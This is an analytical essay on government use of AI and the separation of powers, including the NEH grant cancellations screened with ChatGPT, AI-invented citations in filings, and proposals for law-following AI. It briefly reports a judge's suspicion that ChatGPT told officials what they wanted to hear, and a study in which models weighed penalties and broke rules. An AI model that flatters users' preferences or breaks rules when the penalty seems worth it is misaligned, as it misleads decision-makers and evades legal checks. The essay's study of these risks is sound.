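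The government had cited the case to show that courts may not second-guess an immigration judge's decision on bond. If Jarbou had accepted the citation, she would have given up some of her court's power because of a nonexistent decision. She is a Trump appointee, so partisan hostility is unlikely to explain her criticism. But she might have checked the citation even if her court's power had not been at stake, and she imposed no penalty beyond a warning.

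The executive branch has punished at least one of its own lawyers more severely. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Rips DOJ Goons Over Embarrassing Blunder* cites a Reuters report that a veteran federal prosecutor lost his job in 2026 after filing an AI-generated brief with invented quotations.

### The humanities grants

The best-documented dispute concerned money that Congress had already appropriated. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), ran the review. NEH staff had already rated the grants for any connection to DEI and similar subjects. For each grant with no such rating, Fox gave ChatGPT a short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" without defining DEI.

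In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon lists some of the results. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a museum's whale skeleton and old recordings of the Boston Pops. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answer Fox wanted and given it. That is possible, but even a model with no tendency to please would probably answer yes in many weak cases if the question contained the words "at all".

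Congress had given NEH's chairman authority over the grants. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the cancellation list. He asked DOGE to spare projects where the stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but added that it was "your decision". DOGE's Fox and Cavanaugh refused and sent the cancellation notices under his name, so they made the decision in practice, although McDonald kept the formal authority.

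ChatGPT's real authority is less clear. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for labelling it DEI. But DOGE also cancelled roughly 400 grants without that label, and spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under Biden. A "no" from ChatGPT would therefore have saved few grants. ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for cancellations that Fox and Cavanaugh would probably have made anyway.

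Scholarly associations and people who had lost grants sued in May 2025. The cancellation notices had not mentioned ChatGPT, and neither did the 27 documents the government first gave the court as the record of its decision. In December McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath in January, according to the exhibits in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*.

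On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. Government lawyers had argued that if the grants were classified by viewpoint, ChatGPT did it. She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that officials had adopted its reasons. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices, though not to pay the grants immediately. Particle News reports that the White House has signalled it will challenge the ruling.

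The ruling protected Congress's control of spending, but Congress did not bring the case. The plaintiffs sued to get their grants back, much as the importers in the tariff cases sued to stop paying. Once they sued, McMahon could force the executive to reveal how it had decided to cancel the grants, which the plaintiffs could not have done alone.

### What an agency has to explain

American agencies must give the courts a reasoned explanation for what they do. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency doubted that automatic belts would do much good, because drivers could detach them, but it had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data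 and give a satisfactory explanation connecting the facts to its choice.

This duty does not forbid using AI, just as it does not forbid delegating to staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed assistants to sift and analyse the evidence. An official could probably have a model sort ten thousand public comments on a proposed rule. If the model left out a serious objection and the agency never answered it, a court could strike down the rule, even though the mistake was the model's. Such omissions are easier to catch than most because the person who sent the objection would know that the agency had ignored it.

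An agency must also defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so it cannot ask a model for better ones after someone sues. The problem is harder if officials decide for one reason and have a model write a more respectable one before they announce the decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. But challengers normally need internal agency documents to show that a reason is contrived.

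McMahon relied on both *State Farm* and the census case when she found the NEH record incomplete. She decided the case on other grounds, so she did not rule that screening grants with ChatGPT is unreasonable in itself. Prompts will not always become public. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to agencies, normally treats internal deliberations as outside the record unless there are signs of bad faith. An agency might have to disclose model output it used to select grants, but not a conversation in which a lawyer asked the model for help with a draft.

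A dispute over teen pregnancy grants more directly tested the duty to explain. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began requiring programmes receiving the grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the funding notices supported the idea with seven citations. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and organisations that sued, looked up each one. Two of the articles did not exist. Three citations named real authors but the wrong journals, and the articles HHS might have meant did not support its claims.

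Judge Christopher Cooper called such citations "a hallmark" of AI. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* reports that he also found the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. Cooper's (2026) *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* barred HHS from carrying out much of the policy while the case continues. Langreo's (2026) *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* explains that he did not restore funding the department had cancelled in June for more than 50 programmes.

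Cooper inferred the use of AI from the citations, and the legal fault would have been the same if an employee had invented them. The policy's more basic problem was that it conflicted with the statute. Congress had reserved three-quarters of the money for copying programmes that rigorous studies had already shown to work, while HHS admitted in its own notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. If the department had cited real but weak studies, the conflict would have remained but attracted less attention.

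The case is the closest so far to a challenge to an AI-drafted rule, though it concerned funding notices rather than a regulation. No widely reported ruling has yet dealt with a regulation that an agency admits to drafting with AI. The Transportation Department's plan to write rules with Gemini could lead to such a ruling.

### What a judge has to decide

Courts have a different duty when they interpret a statute. From 1984 they generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now use independent judgment to decide whether an agency has stayed within its powers. They may learn from the agency's reading, but they cannot adopt it just because the statute is unclear. If Congress has given the agency discretion, the court decides how far that discretion extends.

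The Supreme Court was concerned with judges' independence from agencies and did not discuss software. Judges already rely on briefs and their clerks' drafts, and asking a model to find precedents is probably no worse. But a judge who adopts a model's reading without working through the statute still defers to someone else, now a technology company instead of an agency.

A judge's use of AI might also give the agency back the deference that *Loper Bright* ended. Suppose the trucking agency had asked a model whether "motor carrier" could cover software companies, and had used the favourable answer in its rule. A judge who put a similar question to the same model might get a similar answer, and take it as independent confirmation that the agency was right.

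If a judge delegated a decision to AI, nobody could easily detect it. An appeals court decides legal questions afresh, so it can correct a wrong answer, but it does not ask how the judge reached it. Judges' deliberations are confidential, and a losing party cannot normally demand a clerk's prompts as the humanities grantees demanded Fox's. The main safeguard is the judge's own concern for doing the job properly and for the court's reputation.

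Members of Congress have neither duty. Courts decide whether a statute is constitutional and what it means, but they do not ask whether the members who voted for it had read more than an AI summary. This may be one reason no court or president has prominently challenged Congress's use of AI.

### Mistakes that leave no case

Invented citations are among the easiest mistakes to catch because checking them takes minutes and the result is hard to dispute. The lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected about 1,600 court documents from 35 countries that contain AI errors, including 1,116 from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Others contribute examples to his database, so it includes only mistakes that someone noticed and reported.

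A made-up example shows how misleading such a collection could be. Officials produce 1,000 documents with AI. Twenty contain an invented citation, and opponents catch 18 of them. Another 60 omit something important but seem plausible, and opponents catch three. Invented citations would then account for 86 per cent of the known cases but only a quarter of the 80 defective documents. If both sides had relied on the same misreading of a statute, that error might not appear in the collection.

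Successes also go unrecorded. An aide who uses AI to find a hidden transfer of power need not say so, and an official who corrects a model's mistake before publication creates no dispute. The known cases therefore cannot show whether AI has weakened or strengthened checks between the branches overall.

These cases show that existing checks work when a mistake is easy to prove and someone with a stake in it can get to court. They are much weaker evidence that officeholders' ambition drives those checks. Ellis and Jarbou came across the AI errors while deciding cases that other people had brought, and Grassley, McMahon and Cooper took up disputes that outsiders had started. The cases also don't test what happens when rivals use the same AI tool. The published accounts describe people looking up citations, watching video and questioning witnesses, and do not mention anyone using AI to find the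 errors.

The problem with the Michigan filing could easily have been harder to catch. If the government's lawyer had cited a real decision and the model had omitted a later one that limited it, Jarbou would have found the right case at the cited page, and the quotation would have matched. She would have learned of the later decision only if the detainee's lawyers or her own staff had found it, and they might have used the same model.

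## What could keep ambition connected to delegated judgment?

An officeholder may fail to resist an encroachment because she doesn't know about it or because she doesn't mind it. Most proposed remedies address ignorance by giving rival branches different tools, more experts or better arguments. These would help officeholders notice an encroachment, judge it and build an objection, but would do much less to make them decide to resist or want to persist. Members of Congress who care little about its powers also have little reason to fund such remedies.

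### Separate contracts and different models

A branch that buys its own AI tools is protected when the executive drops a supplier, but not when the executive's regulators cause the supplier to withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. To guard against a withdrawal, the branch needs a second supplier whose product its staff already know. The House can do this fairly easily because it has approved chatbots from several companies. The officials who run each chamber's computer systems have a reason to set up a second supplier whatever they think of the president, because they would have to deal with an outage.

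Using different models also helps because they may miss different defects. In the earlier example of 100 defects, a rival using the drafters' own tool found none of the 20 that remained. A different tool that catches only half of all defects would find ten of them if its misses were unrelated to the first tool's, so a second model can be worth using even when it is plainly worse than the first. But nobody has published a test of how far leading models' misses overlap on real bills, and products with different brand names may use the same model. A branch would need contracts that require suppliers to name the underlying model and announce when they change it.

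A rule that no two branches may use the same model could backfire, because the executive branch buys the most AI and might claim the best model. Congress could instead review important bills with two models from different developers, whatever the executive uses. That would help Congress notice problems in a bill, provided somebody reads both reviews.

### Experts who work for the institution

Caputo (2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, in which technological change forces agencies to become more sophisticated, making them harder for the generalists in Congress and the courts to understand. He argues that the law has responded by reviewing agencies' procedures instead of the substance of their decisions, and that the accumulated procedural requirements slow agencies down without putting them under democratic control.

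Rozenshtein wants Congress to restore the Office of Technology Assessment and expand the Congressional Research Service's knowledge of AI. He would also offer judges technical education and let courts appoint AI experts. A revived technology office could test whether a model that an agency uses to screen grants works as the agency claims, or compare the tools that Congress buys. It would not normally check whether a trucking rule changes the agency's legal powers, which is a job for lawyers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, has also had a technology assessment team since 2019. Hiring more lawyers at the Research Service might therefore do more to protect the separation of powers than reviving the technology office.

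The Congressional Budget Office is the best evidence that in-house experts can provide a check when the majority will not. It publishes its estimates, so the minority and the press can use the ones the majority would rather ignore. Congress could ask for a similar public report on each major bill or rule, listing the clauses that move power between branches.

But Congress created the budget office when a president was openly refusing to spend money it had appropriated, and a majority loyal to the president would have little reason to fund another office that might criticize him. Rozenshtein concedes that expertise "doesn't guarantee political will", because Congress and the courts might understand AI and still defer to the executive. That seems a greater risk in Congress, which can ignore a warning, than in the courts, where a judge with a case to decide normally has to rule one way or the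 other.

### Speeding up AI in the courts and Congress

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive at the other branches' expense unless policy prevents it. Governments can control data centres and models centrally more easily than they can control a workforce. A single president can also use AI more decisively than a Congress whose members mostly follow their parties, and the executive has more work for AI to do.

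They suggest that keeping the branches in balance may require "differential acceleration", or speeding up AI in the courts and Congress relative to the executive. They pose this as a research question, with the judiciary as the priority, and ask which tools would help judges without compromising other judicial values. For Congress, they ask whether AI could help members negotiate and draft laws quickly when the executive misuses its own AI systems. They also ask whether those executive systems could send committees real-time updates, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders.

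The acceleration would have to help one side more than the other because legal disputes are contests. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that legal outcomes often depend on whose work is better, so neither side necessarily gains when both become more productive. Giving every branch the same assistant might leave the balance between them roughly unchanged, although it would help offices with few staff more than it would help the White House.

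In his lecture, Rozenshtein acknowledged obstacles to restraining the executive's AI. A president can veto limits on presidential power, and polarisation makes a two-thirds vote to override the veto hard to imagine. The executive can also interpret a law narrowly or classify the systems the law covers. An inspector general for AI might become too close to the agencies it inspects. He said both parties want presidential power when they control it.

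Congress can avoid some of these obstacles by improving its own tools, since each chamber decides which software its staff may use. Getting members to use the tools on Congress's behalf is harder. Many of the House's Copilot licences have gone unused, and a member loyal to the president can use a better assistant to defend the president more quickly. In courts, the danger is instead that judges may hand over substantive work, as some did in the Pakistani experiment. A court that adopted AI quickly might catch more of an agency's mistakes but do less of the judging itself.

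### Using AI as an opponent

An office could have a model argue against the office's own draft before release and against a rival's draft as soon as it arrives. An article in Lawfare describes a model answering questions from the oral argument in *TikTok v. Garland*, a federal appeals case. On one question, its first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him. But when another question misstated what an earlier case had decided, the model accepted the mistake and reasoned from it. An office that wants serious criticism of its draft should therefore give the model the statute and the cases, not just the office's account of them.

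Lawyers already have a selfish reason to test a brief that an opponent will attack, as Justice Scalia did with his liberal counter-clerks. They have much less reason to test a decision not to object, so that review has to be automatic. A chamber could set its AI tools to end every summary of a bill or rule with the strongest argument that the text takes power from Congress. Aides would then see the argument even in offices that didn't want to look for it.

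This would produce false alarms. Suppose staff run the review on 1,000 provisions, ten of which transfer power. The tool flags eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. Staff receive about 58 warnings, of which about one in seven is correct. At 20 minutes each, checking the warnings takes about 19 hours, compared with 333 hours for checking all 1,000 provisions. But an aide who has just checked six false alarms may not check the seventh warning.

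### A named official who has to answer

When an AI system makes a bad decision, the victim may have nobody to hold responsible. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue the warden for violating the Constitution. If an AI system running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have no remedy in a state with strong legal immunity, because the system is not a legal person and the staff who withheld the medicine did not know the note was false.

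One remedy is a rule requiring a named official to state and defend the reasons for each important decision. This would help most with judging and persisting, because officials who expect questions have a reason to understand the answer and to stand by it. The flying experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick offers some evidence of the effect on judging.

A signature alone achieves little, as the humanities grant cancellations sent in Michael McDonald's name showed. Since 2011 the House has required a statement of constitutional authority with each new bill, but many members just cite a broad clause, and a model could write such a statement in seconds. The named official should therefore have to answer questions in person, and should have enough time to prepare. An official who must approve 400 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Rozenshtein warns that requiring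 a person to approve what the AI does, known as a "human-in-the-loop" requirement, can turn into rubber-stamping.

Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that courts are too slow to keep up with AI. The humanities ruling, which came 13 months after the cancellations, supports his argument. A congressional committee can question an official much sooner, and its members need only a partisan motive to do it. Judges can impose the rule on their own chambers, as Neals and Wingate partly did when they tightened their review of drafts. Agency heads have less reason to welcome the rule because it removes a convenient excuse.

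The rule should also cover decisions not to object. Agencies already send the White House written recommendations on bills that Congress has passed. The rule could require a named lawyer to certify in each recommendation that he or she has checked the bill for losses of presidential power, and to list any found. When an agency issues a major rule, a committee's chief counsel could do the same for losses of congressional power.

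### Building restraint into the AI

All these proposals still rely on a person to object. O'Keefe and colleagues would also have the AI refuse to break the law, while otherwise serving its user loyally. They are writing about AI agents, mainly future ones that could do anything an expert can do at a computer. They contrast this law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when getting caught would hurt its user more than breaking it would help.

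In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry most about AI agents in government. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator currently needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution. Obedient AI agents would remove that obstacle. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress fund government agents only if the agents pass a specified test of whether they follow the law. Congress has a motive to impose that condition when it distrusts the president, and a president who needs the money may find a spending bill harder to veto than a separate bill.

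Anthropic takes a related approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the values it wants the model to have. The constitution compares Claude to the many people whose help past illegitimate seizures of power required, and asks it to refuse such help even if Anthropic requests it. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections and the press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. Claude is supposed to do this even where the law does not require it. Anthropic says that some models it trains for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution.

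A refusal of this kind stops an encroachment before a rival branch has to notice it and does not depend on an official's courage, but it does not repair any of the five steps. Suppose a president wants the tax agency to audit political opponents, and the plan needs 20 officials, each with a 2 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently and one refusal stops the plan, it fails about 33 per cent of the time. If copies of one model do the work and the model has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the plan fails 80 per cent of the time.

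The comparison changes if the officials are a little braver. If each of the 20 had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, at least one would refuse 88 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the model. The calculation assumes that every copy of the model behaves alike, so a request that gets past one gets past them all. The president's staff could also keep rewording the request until the model complied.

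Training does not yet make models refuse dependably. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that developers' methods often fail in leading models. Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested 12 language models in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* and found that stating the penalty for breaking a rule could lead a model to weigh the penalty against the benefits and break the rule. The executive can also reject a supplier that insists on limits, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic, and look for a more obedient one.

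### Whose values, and whose law?

Someone must decide what a model is trained to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues recall the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google tuned it to show a range of people. They would rely mainly on law because it has more democratic legitimacy than a company's ethics. People also broadly agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about it.

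This is a good answer for an agent asked to hack a rival candidate's email, but it works poorly for many disputes between branches, because the branches disagree about what the law is. If a president wanted to keep troops abroad past the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day deadline, a law-following agent would have to decide whether the deadline was binding. It could predict how a court would rule, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules binding the executive are unlikely to reach a court. If it followed the Office of Legal Counsel, it would be following the president's own lawyers, who approved the torture memorandum in 2002. If it ignored them, it might interfere with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that constitutional question open.

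O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that scholars discussed whether such a system should follow a law's text or its purpose. Developers would have to choose, and the system would apply their choice automatically and on a large scale. A court ruling could have the same reach. A single district judge who could change how every law-following agent read a statute would have extraordinary power, so the original paper suggests that randomly chosen panels of judges hear such disputes first.

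Existing law may also have gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. An agency that lawfully inspected ten companies a year could use AI agents to inspect 10,000. Each inspection might be legal, but together they could give the agency a degree of control Congress never considered.

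### Trained values and rival interests

In *Federalist* 51 Madison wrote, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." O'Keefe and colleagues quote him and suggest that law-following AI systems would be "a bit more angelic than many humans", so the government could spend less on policing them. Madison instead wanted officials' selfish aims to offset one another, so that nobody had to know in advance which officials were good.

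Someone has to get a model's trained values right in advance, and a shared model brings the same values to every branch. If the model had wrongly concluded that the emergency tariffs were lawful, the president's lawyers, a senator's aide and a judge's clerk could all have received that answer, whereas rival human lawyers would probably have disagreed. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as powerful actors in their own right, which need checks like those on governments and companies. A model that can stop a president needs such checks, as does the company that trains it.

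Madison might still have accepted some restraints trained into AI models. He called the government's dependence on the people the primary control, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". A model that refused to help cancel an election could be one more precaution. But a Senate tool that refused to attack a president's disputed claim because it judged the claim lawful would deprive Congress of an advocate. Developers could reduce this danger by limiting refusals to flagrant abuses and letting the model argue either side of a contested question. Such a model would do little, however, about encroachments that look like ordinary drafting, such as the trucking agency's new definition.

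Another idea from some workshop participants was to give AI systems duties of loyalty to others as well as the user, perhaps even to "the Constitution". A Senate tool could similarly have a duty to the Senate as well as to the senator using it. It would then have to point out a loss of Senate power even to a senator who preferred not to hear about it. This comes closer than the other proposals to Madison's link between the person and the rights of the office. But someone would have to define the Senate's interests, and a majority loyal to the president might say they were the same as the president's.

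### What works without institutional motives?

| Proposal | Steps it helps with | What happens if officeholders do not care about their branch's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts and two models | Notice, judge, build | Technical staff can still arrange them, but members may ignore the results |
| In-house experts | Notice, judge | Outsiders can use the findings, if the experts publish them |
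| Faster AI in courts and Congress | Notice, build | Judges still have cases to decide, while members use it for party aims |
| AI as an opponent | Notice, judge, build | It runs only if someone has made it automatic |
| A named official | Judge, persist | Fear of blame can replace loyalty, if someone asks questions |
| Law-following AI | None, since it blocks the act itself | It can still refuse plainly illegal orders, if the government has to use it |

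If officeholders lack institutional motives, the proposals most likely to work are those that help people with other motives. A published list of transferred powers could alert a company facing inspections, and a named official gives the opposing party someone to question. If the company sued, a judge would have to respond even if nobody in Congress wanted to. None of the proposals would give a senator a reason to vote against a president of the same party.

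Congress would still have to adopt some of these rules while one party held the presidency. It could delay their start until after the next presidential election, so that neither party could be sure, when Congress voted, of benefiting from a weaker check. A president near the end of a second term would also have less personal reason to veto them. But a later Congress could repeal the rules once its majority knew who had won.
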